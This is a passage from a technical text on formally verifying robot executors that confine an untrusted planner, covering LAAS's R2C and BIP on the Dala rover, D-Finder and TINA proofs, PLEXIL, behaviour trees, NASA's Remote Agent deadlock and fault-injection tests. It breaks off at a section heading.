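### R2C, a filter with its own record

LAAS enforced such rules first with R2C, the "Requests and Replies Checker", and later with a framework called BIP. Ingrand's *LAAS architecture* describes R2C as a filter that sits between OpenPRS and the modules and keeps its own record of the robot's state. A request for a drive passed through it as follows.

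1. OpenPRS sends GoTo, and R2C receives it before the navigation module does.
2. R2C works out from its record which state would follow, and checks that state against a formal model of permitted and forbidden states.
3. If the state is permitted, R2C passes the request on. Otherwise it rejects the request or ends an activity that conflicts with it.
4. When the module later sends a report, R2C first updates its own record and then passes the report up to OpenPRS.

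Bensalem and colleagues reproduce R2C's rule for GoTo. The rover may not drive if it is finding its position with stereo cameras and the stereo process is not running, or if it is relying on GPS and the reception level is below 10%. If either becomes true during a drive, R2C stops the drive. The rule is therefore stronger than a precondition, which applies only when the request arrives. None of the five types covers a condition that must hold throughout an activity. Ingrand later listed checks of such conditions, known as invariants, among the things a robot's skill language may need, along with preconditions, interruptions and time constraints.

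R2C's record was a copy of the modules' state, and it could be out of date because reports of changes took time to arrive. Suppose the stereo process fails at 100 milliseconds and its report takes 4 milliseconds to arrive. If a GoTo request arrives at 102 milliseconds, R2C's record still lists the stereo process as running, so R2C would let the request through and the rover would set off without a current estimate of its position. The same delay can also cause a harmless refusal. If a photograph ends at 100 milliseconds and a request to move arrives at 102, R2C would reject the request because its record still lists the photograph as in progress.

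Powell and colleagues saw this effect when they tested Dala by watching requests and replies from outside. Two events could appear in the wrong order at the interface, but only if they happened within about one message's travel time of each other. The copies therefore disagree rarely and briefly, which makes the fault hard to reproduce.

The R2C filter could start, refuse and stop activities, but Bensalem and colleagues explain that it sat on top of existing modules and could not control how they executed internally.

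### BIP connectors, with the rule inside the executor

BIP (behaviour, interaction, priority) avoids the second copy by making the rules part of the program that runs the modules. A BIP program consists of components that can each make certain moves, connectors that specify which moves may happen together and under what condition, and priorities that determine which move goes first. A central engine runs the program in a repeating cycle. Each component reports its possible next moves to the engine and then waits. The engine checks the connectors' conditions against the components' actual variables, so no second program has to infer their values. It then discards lower-priority moves and carries out one of those that remain. Components waiting for the engine cannot change state between the check and the move, but their variables can still differ from the state of the physical wheels and cameras.

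Each activity on Dala has a controller with two variables, *active* and *done*, which are both false at first. When SetSpeed finishes successfully, its *done* becomes true. The rule for GoTo then takes two connectors:

- The navigation module may start GoTo if *done* is true for both SetParams and SetSpeed.
- It may reject GoTo if *done* is false for either of them, and it then returns the report PARAMS-OR-SPEED-NOT-SET.

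Suppose the planner sends SetParams, GoTo, SetSpeed and GoTo, in that order, and SetParams and SetSpeed each succeed before the next request. The module rejects the first GoTo because only SetParams has succeeded. By the second GoTo, SetSpeed has also succeeded, so the rover sets off.

The two conditions are exact opposites, so one of them always applies. This prevents a deadlock. If the designers had written only the first connector, the module's message handler would take in the early GoTo and wait for SetSpeed to be done. But SetSpeed is a request to the same handler, which cannot read it while holding GoTo. The handler would also hold the token that allows only one module at a time to process a request, so the other modules would stop accepting requests and the whole functional layer would lock.

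Connectors also handle interruptions. When a request to communicate arrives during a drive, a connector joins the antenna module's "abort incompatible activities" move to the wheel module's "abort" move, and adds the reason CANNOT-COMM-AND-MOVE to the drive's final report. Bensalem and colleagues also wrote a simpler language for designers, with phrases such as "r₁ before r₂" and "r₁ does not overlap r₂". A program translates these phrases into connectors.

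### The power limit in numbers

The limit on the total power that Dala's devices draw from their shared bus has the same form, with one connector to accept a device and another to reject it. A run with invented devices and a capacity of 100 watts might go like this.

| Request | Sum to check | Response | Total afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| heater on, 40 W | 0 + 40 = 40 | accept | 40 W |
| laser on, 20 W | 40 + 20 = 60 | accept | 60 W |
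| antenna on, 35 W | 60 + 35 = 95 | accept | 95 W |
| camera on, 15 W | 95 + 15 = 110 | reject, MAX-PWR-EXCEEDED | 95 W |
| heater off | none | accept | 55 W |
| camera on, 15 W | 55 + 15 = 70 | accept | 70 W |

This precondition applies to the whole state because only the sum matters. Rules about pairs of devices could replace it only by being too strict, since any two of these devices, and even some groups of three, can safely run together. The camera's first request may also have been reasonable when the planner made its schedule. If the heater was supposed to finish earlier but the morning was colder than expected, the request came at the wrong time through no fault in the plan.

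Dala needed a separate request for each device, such as CameraStartUsingBattery for the camera, because each service in the BIP version can run only one activity at a time. If all devices had shared a single request, only one device at a time could have registered its use of the battery.

### What a refusal has to report

Refusing the camera request keeps the bus safe, but the planner still has to get the photograph. Powell and colleagues sort the modules' final replies into rejections, interruptions and other outcomes, such as success. A planner has to treat rejections and interruptions differently because a rejected activity never started, while an interrupted one ran in part.

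The reply must also name the rule that caused the rejection. Powell and colleagues point out that a module that rejected every GoTo would satisfy the precondition on GoTo. Without the reason, then, nobody can tell a correct refusal from a faulty one. The planner also needs the reason to decide what to do next. After PARAMS-OR-SPEED-NOT-SET, it should send the settings and try again, but resending them would not help if the camera rule had caused the rejection.

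Dala's reports lack some of the detail needed for this purpose. PARAMS-OR-SPEED-NOT-SET doesn't specify which of the two settings is missing, so a cautious planner has to send both. MAX-PWR-EXCEEDED omits how much power is available and which devices are drawing power. A more useful report would state that the camera needs 15 watts, 5 are free, and the heater is using 40. The planner could then wait for the heater to finish, switch it off, or photograph the rock later. With only the error name, it might keep sending the same request, which is safe but doesn't help it get a picture.

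In *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026) describe a system that returns more detailed refusals to language models. Each refusal identifies the violated contract, briefly explains the problem and, where possible, gives the required next action. For example, the model may be told that a refund was rejected and that it has to check the policy first. Even with this information, a model may not recover. In the healthcare tasks, the share of permitted tasks that Gemini 2.5 Flash completed fell from 90% to 83% because the model did not retry after a refusal, although it was allowed to.

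Explaining the rules to an untrusted planner does not weaken the confinement claim, which covers every planner, including one that has the executor's full code. If a detailed report helps a planner break φ, the proof or one of its premises was already wrong.

Better still, the planner could avoid making such requests. Ingrand asks that a robot's skill language reflect the "necessary consistency" between planning and acting. If the planner's description of GoTo contains the same precondition as the executor's rule, the planner will normally schedule SetSpeed before GoTo, though the executor still has to check each request.

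### Units, deadlines and half-finished work

The planner and the executor can interpret a request differently even when it arrives at the right time. If the planner sends the target (3, 0) to mean three metres ahead, but the navigation module measures from the landing site, the rover will head for the wrong place. If the planner sends a speed of 30 in centimetres per second and the module reads it as metres per second, the speed will be wrong by a factor of a hundred. The numbers have the right type in both cases, and the five timing rules don't cover either error. The contract therefore has to specify the unit and the reference frame, meaning the origin and directions the robot uses to measure positions.

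Such mistakes are common. *ECM Contracts* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier checker that found 190 inconsistencies between reference frames in 180 public ROS projects. The paper proposes contracts that specify a module's behaviour, resources, permissions, recovery and version, in addition to the usual inputs and outputs. In one example, a new version of a gripper program accepts the same inputs as the old one but now needs a graphics processor, which the robot's software has not reserved for it.

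Qin and colleagues reconstructed contracts from the published interfaces of real modules and tested whether these would have predicted failures documented by others. They fixed the checking program before writing the contracts so that they could not adjust it to fit the answers. It predicted 10 of 32 failures in one collection and 10 of 16 in another, while the best existing checks predicted at most 19%, and it raised no false alarms on combinations known to work. This is a clear improvement, but the program still missed about two thirds of the failures in the larger collection. The evidence was strongest for rules about resources that only one module can use at a time and about named parts of an interface that change between versions. They had no documented failures against which to test the rules for permissions and recovery.

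Adding a time limit to a liveness property, which nobody can check, turns it into a safety property that an executor can enforce. For example, "GoTo eventually reports back" becomes "GoTo reports back within 120 seconds", and at 120 seconds the executor can interrupt the drive and report the failure. The contract also has to specify which module's clock it uses, because ten cycles take 400 milliseconds in Dala's wheel module but one second in its navigation module.

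If the executor can interrupt an activity, the activity's contract also has to cover partial completion. The planner needs information about whether the wheels have stopped, where the rover is, and whether a half-sent picture must be resent from the beginning. Different modules may also handle failure in incompatible ways. In one of Qin and colleagues' scenarios, a gripper that fails to grasp an object tries again with more force, while the navigation module operates on the assumption that the robot will retreat to a safe place.

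Whether the planner can repeat an interrupted request depends on how the contract defines that request. Suppose a rover is driving 5 metres to a rock and the executor interrupts it after 3 metres. Repeating "drive 5 metres" would send the rover into the rock or past it, to 8 metres from its starting point. Repeating a GoTo request with the rock's position as the target would take the rover the remaining 2 metres.

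## How an executor is proved correct

An executor can still break the contract written for it. For the Dala rover, Bensalem and colleagues worked towards a proof in five steps. They wrote the modules in GenoM as usual, translated them into a BIP model, and added the safety rules as connectors. They then searched the model for deadlocks with the tool D-Finder. Finally, they ran the checked model on the rover in place of the original modules, so nobody had to rewrite a proved design by hand as a program.

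### From GenoM modules to a BIP model

All GenoM modules share a template, so a program can translate them into BIP. It reads a module's description file and writes a set of small BIP components. Each component has a few locations, such as idle, executing or aborting, and moves between them. A module gets a message handler, a scheduler, several timers and a lock on its internal data. Each of its activities gets two more components, one to run the activity's code and one to start it, abort it and record how it ended. The navigation module, NDD, becomes 27 components with 152 locations and 117 possible interactions, in about 4,000 lines of BIP. The team converted thirteen modules this way and left out only POM, which manages the rover's position estimate and was hardly needed in their experiment.

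Most of the safety rules need little further proof, because the BIP engine checks their conditions before every move. It is harder to prove that the rules together always leave the rover at least one permitted move. On Dala, D-Finder mainly searched for deadlocks, the states in which no move is permitted.

### Why invariants avoid listing every state

The direct way to rule out a deadlock is to list every state and check that the system can leave each one. NDD alone has about 10¹⁴ combinations of locations and values, so a program that checked a million a second would need about three years.

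D-Finder uses invariants instead. An invariant is a statement that is true at the start and that every move preserves, so it holds in every state the system can reach, and nobody has to list those states. The tool computes two kinds. Component invariants (CI) describe the states that a single component can reach when considered alone. Interaction invariants (II) describe how the components limit one another because they have to make certain moves together. D-Finder also works out DIS, the set of states in which no interaction is possible, from the conditions on the connectors. It then looks for a state that satisfies

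CI ∧ II ∧ DIS

If there is none, the model has no deadlock.

Dala's message handlers share a token, which makes a small example. Suppose there are only two handlers, A and B. Each is idle or busy, and the token is free or taken. A handler takes the token and becomes busy in a single move, and later returns the token and becomes idle in a single move.

- CI allows eight combinations, since each of the three components can be in two locations.
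- DIS contains two of the eight. If the token is free and nobody can take it, both handlers must be busy. If the token is taken and nobody can return it, both must be idle.
- II is the statement that exactly one of three things is true: the token is free, A is busy, or B is busy. This holds at the start, when only the first is true, and every move makes one of them false and another true.

All three things are true in the first suspicious combination, and none is true in the second. Invariant II excludes both combinations, so the handlers can never deadlock over the token. Each new component would double the number of combinations but only lengthen the invariant. With thirteen handlers there would be 16,384 combinations, but the invariant would still be a single statement, covering fourteen things instead of three, and the argument would be the same.

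The method can raise false alarms because the invariants usually allow some states that the system can never reach, and one of these may look like a deadlock. D-Finder then computes stronger invariants or searches for a path that leads to the suspected deadlock. If the formula has no solution, however, no reachable state of the model is a deadlock.

Bensalem and colleagues report how long this took for all thirteen modules and for one group of five. The table shows a selection.

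| Model | Components | Combinations of states | Time (min:s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antenna | 20 | 1.0 × 10⁹ | 0:14 |
| LaserRF | 43 | 2.4 × 10²¹ | 1:22 |
| NDD | 27 | 1.0 × 10¹⁴ | 8:16 |
| RFLEX | 56 | 9.0 × 10²⁹ | 9:39 |
| DTM (terrain map) | 34 | 8.9 × 10¹⁹ | 13:42 |
| LaserRF, Aspect, NDD, RFLEX and Antenna together | 171 | 2.9 × 10⁹⁰ | 5:05 |

D-Finder checked Antenna the fastest of the thirteen and DTM the slowest. The times had little to do with the number of states. LaserRF has about 24 million times as many states as NDD, but D-Finder checked it in a sixth of the time. The number of states in the group is roughly the product of the numbers in its five modules, but D-Finder works through components, and the number of those is close to the sum across the modules. An improved version of the tool also helped with the group, as the earlier version had needed more than 40 minutes for groups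 of two and three modules.

### The freshness rule that caused a deadlock

Aspect writes a map of nearby obstacles and NDD reads it to steer. Driving by an old map is dangerous, so the designers allowed NDD to read the map only while its age is below 5. The age goes up by one every five clock ticks, and a tick lasts at least 10 milliseconds, so the limit is about a quarter of a second. D-Finder found that this rule could stop both modules permanently.

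1. NDD receives an Init request, then GoTo once Init has succeeded, and then a second Init, which something aborts almost at once. Aspect has meanwhile finished its own activities and stopped updating the map.
2. The map's age reaches 5, and the rule now forbids NDD to read it.
3. NDD's scheduler is waiting to make exactly that read, so it does not respond to its timer.
4. The timer cannot tick again until the scheduler responds. All the modules' clocks tick together, so every clock stops, including Aspect's.
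5. NDD's message handler is waiting for Init or GoTo to end, and both of them are waiting for the scheduler.

The map can never become fresh again, because the module that would renew it has also stopped. An unverified planner could easily cause this with one unnecessary Init at a bad moment.

A deadlock like this can be unsafe because some of Dala's rules work by interrupting actions already under way. A stuck executor accepts no dangerous requests, but it also cannot interrupt anything, so if the wheels are turning when the clocks stop, it cannot halt them.

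The first repair was a new connector that aborted GoTo whenever the map was too old. It required the scheduler, the map, the lock and GoTo to take a step at the same time. D-Finder then found almost the same deadlock. This time GoTo was already aborting, and an aborting activity cannot take part in a second abort. The connector could not fire without GoTo, so the scheduler stayed stuck.

The second repair made GoTo's part optional. When the map is too old, the scheduler now makes its move whether or not GoTo is executing, and the same move aborts GoTo if it is. This removed the deadlock. The team had repaired the timers inside NDD in much the same way, by letting a component miss a joint move when it was not ready.

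The repair that removed the deadlock also changed the rule. NDD could never read an old map under the original condition, but now it can, provided that doing so ends any drive in progress. This is probably what the designers wanted, since an old map is dangerous only when used for driving. However, the rule as originally worded no longer holds and can't be relied on.

### The cost of running the model

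The engine has to work out every possible interaction before each move, which takes processor time. On a short mission to a single location and back, averaged over five runs, the BIP modules used about 279 seconds of processor time, compared with about 27 for the original GenoM modules. Average processor use rose from 6.3% to 52% with BIP. The mission took about four and a half minutes with either set of modules, and BIP added only about four seconds.

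The rover could handle the extra work because it spends most of a mission waiting for its hardware. Driving four metres takes about 30 seconds, and turning the camera mount takes about 5. A smaller robot with a busier processor might not have had enough spare capacity. Part of the overhead was avoidable, since the engine loops continuously even when it has nothing to do. Limiting it to 25 cycles a second halved the load.

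Bensalem and colleagues made this comparison without the safety rules, so that both versions would do the same job. The tenfold figure therefore covers only the engine's overhead. The rules add connectors, and the engine's work grows with the number of interactions, so the complete controller presumably has a higher overhead.

### What the proof on Dala left out

The largest omission is the C and C++ code inside the modules, which finds obstacles, builds maps and calculates speeds. BIP treats each piece of this code as a single step that always finishes and has no side effects. If the map-building code entered an endless loop, Aspect would stall even though D-Finder had found it free of deadlock. If the code placed an obstacle two metres too far to the left, every proof would still hold. Bensalem and colleagues mention another group that verified the code of a laser navigation component with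 a theorem prover. They consider that work complementary to their own because it verifies code their method does not handle, but limited because it covers one component or algorithm and not how components interact.

The proof also assumes that the translator and the engine are correct. The group result covers five modules, not the whole functional layer. The model counts ticks but does not include real durations. According to its abstract, *Rigorous design of robot software* later added an engine that can run a timed BIP model, but the verification still ignored timing constraints.

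### Adding time with Fiacre and TINA

Foughali, Berthomieu and colleagues (2016), again at LAAS, set out to fill this gap in *Model Checking Real-Time Properties on the Functional Layer of Autonomous Robots*. They automatically translated GenoM modules into Fiacre, a modelling language in which every step has an earliest and a latest time. The programmer supplies a worst-case running time for each piece of code. For example, the code that calculates a speed has a limit of 200 milliseconds, and in the model it can finish at any moment up to then.

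That gives infinitely many possible moments, so no program could list all the states of even a tiny model. TINA, the laboratory's model-checking toolbox, groups the states into classes. States in a class have the same locations and values, and a set of inequalities describes when the next moves can happen. The models here have finitely many classes, and TINA can explore them all.

The team tried this on a wheeled robot called Mana, whose navigation uses four modules. They first checked each module alone to see whether its periodic tasks always finish before their next period begins. For this check, they connected the module to an artificial client that can send any request at any time. The client stands in for every possible planner, which is how a model checker handles "for every planner" in the confinement claim. For the module that controls the wheels, TINA built about 10.9 million classes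 in 18 minutes, and both periodic tasks passed. The tasks in the other three modules also passed.

Proving modules one at a time doesn't guarantee that they will meet their deadlines together. Each of the four modules met its deadlines alone, but when the team combined them, only one of the five tasks still did. This was the motion planner, which has 500 milliseconds for each round, while the others have 50. The modules lock the data they share, so a task may have to wait for another module to finish reading or writing. No task could get stuck forever, and doubling the period of the task that drives the wheels was enough for it to meet its deadlines.

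The most useful result from this work is that the activity driving the wheels ends within 72 milliseconds of a stop request. The bound is exact, because TINA found a counterexample for 71 milliseconds. At 2 metres per second, Mana covers about 14 centimetres in that time. To keep a rover away from a ledge, a designer has to add this distance to the braking distance.

The 72-millisecond figure assumes that the programmers' worst-case times are right and that every task has its own processor core, which Foughali and colleagues acknowledge is seldom true on a real robot. For the four modules together, they also replaced the artificial client with one that follows a navigation scenario, in which a stop request can come at any moment, so the figure holds only for that scenario. If a planner sent a burst of other requests just before the stop, the delay might be longer, and the proof does not cover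 that case.

### PLEXIL and proofs about a whole language

NASA took a different approach with PLEXIL, a language for the plans that an executive carries out on board a spacecraft. Any property that holds for the language itself holds for every plan written in it. A plan is a tree of nodes with conditions attached. In one example, a rover repeatedly drives a metre and takes a picture until a wheel sticks or it has taken ten pictures.

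Dowek, Muñoz and Păsăreanu built a mathematical framework for the language in 2007. At its base are rules for how a single node changes state, and later versions had 42 of them. The rules that could apply to the same node have a fixed order of priority, so at most one of them takes effect, and all the nodes that can move do so at the same time. From this they proved determinism with PVS, a program that checks mathematical proofs. If → stands for one step of execution, determinism means that

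a → b and a → c together imply b = c

A plan always runs the same way when given the same events. Engineers who rehearse it on the ground can therefore expect the same behaviour in flight, if the events match those in the rehearsal and the executive follows the rules.

Dowek, Muñoz and Rocha (2010), in *Rewriting Logic Semantics of a Plan Execution Language*, rewrote the rules in a form that a computer could execute, in about a thousand lines, and ran a variety of example plans. They found two design faults. One version of the rules for assigning values to variables let assignments interleave, although everything in a step should happen at once. Some definitions also lacked detail, which could send a plan into an endless loop. Neither fault contradicted what had been proved, since a deterministic language can consistently do the wrong thing.

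Four years later, Biatek, Whalen and colleagues (2014), in *Analysis and Testing of PLEXIL Plans*, found two more faults while translating plans into Java and generating tests from them. If the condition in an if-then-else statement had the value "unknown", the node stopped responding. A missing rule also let nodes run out of sequence, and a test of this case crashed NASA's reference executive. The PLEXIL team fixed both faults. Biatek and colleagues asked why the earlier formal work had missed them, and part of their answer was "Formal ≠ correct". They also said that testing had found the faults with some luck. The earlier proofs covered only the properties that people had chosen to check, and none of these involved a condition with an unknown value.

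### Skills, behaviour trees and the price of a question

LAAS's later work on skills shows how long exhaustive checking can take. The drone mission that Ingrand proved and flew with ProSkill has only six basic skills, plus one that combines them and one that monitors the battery. TINA took more than 112 hours to explore it and found about 1.5 billion classes. Some of the results surprised Ingrand but turned out to be right. For example, the mission can overrun its time limit because at one point the drone waits for a good position estimate, with no limit on the wait. Few teams would repeat such a long computation after every small change to a mission. Ingrand also doubts that the skills and the functional modules could be checked together, since each model alone is already almost too large.

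Many roboticists now use behaviour trees for the same layer. A behaviour tree is a hierarchy of nodes that the robot runs through repeatedly, and each pass is called a tick. The leaves test conditions or start actions, and return success, failure or "still running" to the nodes above them. A sequence node, for instance, runs its children from left to right until one fails. In *A formal implementation of Behavior Trees to act in robotics*, Ingrand (2025) translated such trees into Fiacre and, as with ProSkill, executed the model he had checked. His drone tree gave 49 million classes in an hour and 16 minutes. Among other things, he proved that if the battery is critical, the drone will attempt to land within two ticks.

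Serbinowska, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *BehaVerify*, rebuilt the drone tree in their own tool and reached an apparently opposite result, finding that the drone can fail to land when its battery is critical. The failure comes from a type of sequence node that resumes where it left off. When the battery is low, the drone sets off for the charging station, and that action returns "still running". At the next tick, the sequence resumes at that action and skips the battery check to its left, so the tree does not react if the battery becomes critical on the way.

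Both results can be true. Ingrand's property applies at the moment when the battery check has just finished with the result "critical", but in the case that Serbinowska and colleagues found, the check never runs. His proof covers what the drone does once it has found the battery critical, though a reader could easily take it for a proof about the battery itself. Serbinowska and colleagues' result also calls for some caution, because the two tools follow different conventions for sequence nodes and the rebuilt tree is therefore only the closest possible equivalent. They nevertheless place the flaw in the tree and expect that Ingrand's tools could find it as well, given enough time and the right question.

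They attribute the discovery to the speed of verification. When checking a property takes a minute or less, people check more properties, and one of the extra ones concerned the battery. BehaVerify treats a whole tick as one step, where a simpler encoding has a step for every node the tick visits. On a test tree with 263 nodes, this cut the time for checking one property from 53 seconds to 0.11. Checking that the rebuilt drone stays below its maximum height took 87 seconds at first, and half a second after they rewrote the tree to rely less on remembered positions.

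The same tool, BehaVerify, can check trees in which a small neural network makes some of the decisions. In one experiment, a network steered a drone across a 10-by-10 grid with 22 obstacles. It chose each move from four numbers, the coordinates of the drone and its goal, so there were only 10,000 possible inputs, and BehaVerify recorded the network's answer to each. Serbinowska and colleagues tried two networks, one that had reproduced its training examples perfectly and one with an accuracy of 99.95%. They proved a safety property for both, that the drone would never hit an obstacle. The liveness property, that the drone always reaches its goal, held only for the perfect network (leaving aside goals placed on an obstacle). The other network's few wrong answers could make the drone stop on the way and stay there.

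The amount of computation this method needs depends on the number of possible inputs and hardly at all on the size of the network. A planner that reads sentences or camera images would need an impossibly long table of answers.

### One layer in detail, the others in outline

If a joint model of all the layers is too large, engineers can check the executive layer in detail against rough models of the others, as Raïs and colleagues do.

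The method depends on the choice of the first rough model. Their simplest functional layer can report success, failure or interruption in any order and at any time. Any real functional layer that uses the same messages can behave only in ways this model already allows, so if no run of the model breaks a rule, no run with the real layer does either. They propose to model the layer above in the same way, as a planner that may send any request or interruption at any moment. This model covers every planner that anyone could build, as the artificial client did for Mana.

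Such a model takes little effort, but it proves little that depends on the physical robot, so Raïs and colleagues had to add the battery before they could prove that the robot eventually stops driving. Each added detail also removes behaviours from the model, so the result holds only if the real software lacks those behaviours too. In the model with the battery, the functional layer rejects a drive command when the charge is too low. The proof would not apply to a robot whose code lacked this check. Raïs and colleagues have not yet shown that their code includes it, and they name this as future work.

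## When the running code differed from what was proved

The third premise of the confinement argument is that the running executor enforces the contract. A proof about a model supports this premise only if the program on the robot behaves as the model does. NASA and LAAS both found cases where this did not hold. NASA checked part of the software that later controlled a spacecraft, but a different part deadlocked in flight. LAAS gave Dala's controller hundreds of missions with requests missing, added or out of order, and found faults that no proof had revealed.

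### NASA's check of the Remote Agent

NASA launched the probe Deep Space 1 in October 1998 to test twelve new technologies. One was the Remote Agent, which consisted of a planner, an executive that carried out the plans, and a program that diagnosed faults. The Remote Agent sent its commands to the probe's ordinary flight software.

In *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, Havelund, Lowry and colleagues describe how a group at NASA's Ames Research Center applied the model checker SPIN to part of the executive in April and May 1997, early in its development. The executive ran many tasks at once. A task that required a condition, such as the camera being on, locked that condition in a table so that no other task would change it. A monitoring task called the daemon slept until the table or the record of the spacecraft's state changed. It then compared the two and interrupted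 any task whose condition no longer held.

The group wrote a 500-line model of these operations, based on about 3,000 lines of Lisp, and checked two rules. A task must release all its locks before it ends. If a locked condition fails, every task that relies on it must eventually end, either by itself or because the daemon aborts it.

SPIN found five errors. One broke the rule about releasing locks, three broke the rule about failed conditions, and the fifth only wasted time by running some code twice. The lock error was easy to overlook. The Remote Agent's programmers had protected a task against interruption everywhere except during the release, so a task interrupted at that moment ended with its lock still in place. The programmers thought testing would probably not have found such errors.

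Each search took at most 20 seconds, but building the model had taken about 12 person-weeks. The group had also used their judgement to decide which details to leave out, and had not proved that the model kept every error in the code. All the errors SPIN found in the model turned out to be real errors in the Lisp program, but the program could still have contained errors if SPIN had found none.

### A signal lost between a test and a wait

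One of the five errors was in the daemon. Before going back to sleep, it checked whether anything had changed while it was working. If a change came just after this check, the daemon missed it and went to sleep. In May 1999, the same kind of error in another part of the executive stopped the Remote Agent in flight.

That part contained two tasks that took turns. Each waited for a signal from the other, did some work and sent a signal back. Every signal increased a counter. Before waiting, a task compared the counter with the value it had saved last time. If the counter had gone up, the signal had already arrived and the task could continue; otherwise it waited. The table shows this procedure for two tasks, A and B, with invented counter values.

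| Step | Event | Counter | Value A remembers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A compares the values, finds no new signal and decides to wait | 7 | 7 |
| 2 | the scheduler pauses A and runs B | 7 | 7 |
| 3 | B sends its signal, but no task is waiting for it yet | 8 | 7 |
| 4 | B starts to wait for A's next signal | 8 | 7 |
| 5 | A resumes and starts to wait, without looking at the counter again | 8 | 7 |

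Each task now waits for a signal that only the other can send. The deadlock occurs only if B's signal arrives between A's test and its wait. If B had sent the signal before step 1, A would have read 8 and carried on, and if B had sent it after step 5, it would have woken A. The repair is to put the test and the wait in a critical section, which stops the scheduler from switching tasks between them. The 1997 group had proposed the same repair for the daemon.

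Accounts differ slightly on which tasks were involved. *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* (Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, 1999) places both tasks inside the executive, while Havelund's group had heard that the failure concerned a handshake between a planner process and an executive process.

The Remote Agent took control of the probe on the morning of Monday, 17 May. It made a plan, replaced it when the operators simulated a camera stuck in the "on" position, photographed asteroids for navigation, and started the ion engine. At about seven the next morning, the operators noticed that it had not switched the engine off as planned. By late afternoon they had traced the problem to the missing critical section.

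### Why testing missed it and a weekend search found it

More than 300 hours of system-level testing had not produced this deadlock. According to Nayak and colleagues, the two tasks had raced each other thousands of times on the ground without deadlocking. If 3,000 races produce no failure, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than about one race in a thousand fails. That bound applies in flight only if the timing there is like the timing in the tests, and small differences in the operating environment can change how a scheduler interleaves tasks.

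Bernard, Dorais and colleagues (2000) explain in *Remote Agent Experiment* that most tests examined the software's descriptions of the spacecraft, and tested the underlying engines only as a side effect. They thought this was reasonable for code that had run unchanged for years, but some of the code was newer.

After the failure, the Ames group tried to find the error without help from the people who already had. On Friday afternoon, some members read the executive's code and picked out about 700 suspicious lines. On Saturday they gave these to a second team, made up of the other members, without saying which part they suspected. The second team wrote a simplified version in Java, which a program called Java PathFinder translated into SPIN's language. By Sunday morning SPIN had reported the deadlock.

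The search was quick partly because several members recognised the pattern from 1997. It is therefore better evidence of how fast a model checker can confirm a suspicion than of how fast it would find an unexpected error in the whole program. Charles Pecheur, who took part, wrote on a slide that verification had found the bug "two years ago". This slightly overstates the result, since the 1997 group had found the same mistake in different code. Havelund and colleagues say they had not checked the code that failed because they wanted to evaluate the method rather than approve the Remote Agent, and because programmers wrote the faulty part after the check had ended.

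Ron Garret, who designed the executive's programming language, gives another explanation in *LISP in Space*, a CoRecursive interview about the project. As he remembers it, a formal analysis had shown that programs written in his language could not deadlock in this way if they used only the language's own constructs. One programmer could not get the behaviour he needed from those constructs, so he called a lower-level Lisp function. Garret blames himself for not telling the programmer about the restriction.

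Some of Garret's memories conflict with NASA's reports. For example, he recalls the team freeing the stuck program and letting it continue, whereas Bernard and colleagues write that the team stopped the run. His explanation of the bug is more plausible. In the code fragment that Havelund and colleagues print, the task reads the event counter using a double colon, which Lisp requires for names that a package has not made public but also accepts for public ones. If Garret is right, the proof relied on an assumption about programmers that no tool enforced.

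### Stopping a stuck executive

The deadlock did not endanger the spacecraft, because its safety did not depend on the executive. All messages between the Remote Agent and the flight software passed through a small manager program. The operators or the spacecraft's own fault protection could send the manager a single command to cut off the Remote Agent and shut it down.

Nayak and colleagues concluded that the Remote Agent could then harm the probe only by using too much memory, processor time or radio capacity, or by sending improper commands. They tested the effect of overuse by having the Remote Agent run a script that used up those resources. To catch improper commands, engineers reviewed the commands from rehearsed missions, and a program compared them with the flight rules. These checks are good evidence about the rehearsed missions, but they do not cover every command the Remote Agent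 could have sent.

The ion engine was still running when the executive stopped. Rayman (1999) reports in *Dr. Marc Rayman's Mission Log* that a back-up command switched it off, and that the Remote Agent had issued this command when it started the engine. A similar precaution would help a rover. If every request to drive also set a stop time in the wheel hardware, the wheels would stop even if the executor deadlocked.

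The first run had met about 70% of the experiment's objectives. For the rest, the team designed a new six-hour mission and tested it overnight, along with a repair for the bug. The project's managers approved the mission for Friday but refused to send the repair because it needed more testing. They judged that the deadlock was very unlikely to recur within six hours, and the team prepared a procedure in case it did.

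The deadlock did not recur, and the Remote Agent met the remaining objectives. But a message about the engine's state was lost on its way from the flight software, and from then on the Remote Agent's record of that state was wrong. The error was harmless this time. Bernard and colleagues say that repeating such messages at regular intervals would have prevented it. The team had known about this weakness but considered the repair unnecessary for an experiment.

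### 293 bad missions for Dala

The fault on Deep Space 1 appeared by chance, whereas Powell and colleagues deliberately looked for faults in Dala's functional layer by imitating a bad planner. They wrote a valid mission in which the rover drives to several places, takes pictures and communicates with an orbiter. A program then made 300 altered versions by deleting requests, inserting extra ones or swapping pairs. OpenPRS rejected seven as obviously faulty, which left 293. They ran the tests on a simulated robot because such missions could make a real one dangerous.

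Each mission ran on three executors: the standard GenoM version, an early version built with BIP, and a later BIP version corrected in response to tests of the early one. BIP is the framework that puts the safety rules into a checked model and runs that model. A separate program checked the recorded requests and replies against the 21 timing rules. One set of missions took about 25 hours to run, but the analysis took only half an hour, so the team could refine a rule without repeating the missions.

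A mission counted as good if the executor never hung, never let a forbidden request through, and never enforced a rule without reason.

| Missions out of 293 | GenoM | First BIP version | Second BIP version |
|---|---|---|---|
| executor hung | 0 | 42 | 1 |
| at least one missed enforcement | 74 | 40 | 11 |
| at least one needless enforcement | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| bad in any of these ways | 76 | 80 | 12 |
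| good | 74.1% | 72.7% | 95.9% |

The early BIP version thus did slightly worse than the unproved software it was meant to replace. Splitting the results by type of rule helps explain why. For each type, the next table gives the share of cases in which each executor enforced a rule when it should have.

| Rule | GenoM | First BIP version | Second BIP version |
|---|---|---|---|
| initialise a module before using it | 100% | 95.7% | 99.7% |
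| interrupt an activity when an overriding request arrives | 99.7% | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| complete the required activities first | 0% | 0% | 99.4% |
| never run two given activities together | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| all rules | 93.1% | 96.3% | 99.7% |

GenoM scored 93.1% overall even though it never enforced two of the four types of rule, because most of the situations that called for enforcement in these missions involved the other two. It would never have stopped a planner that kept sending GoTo before SetSpeed. An overall percentage is therefore weak evidence of confinement, which requires every rule to hold against every planner.

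### A missing rule, a faulty translator and a wrong manual

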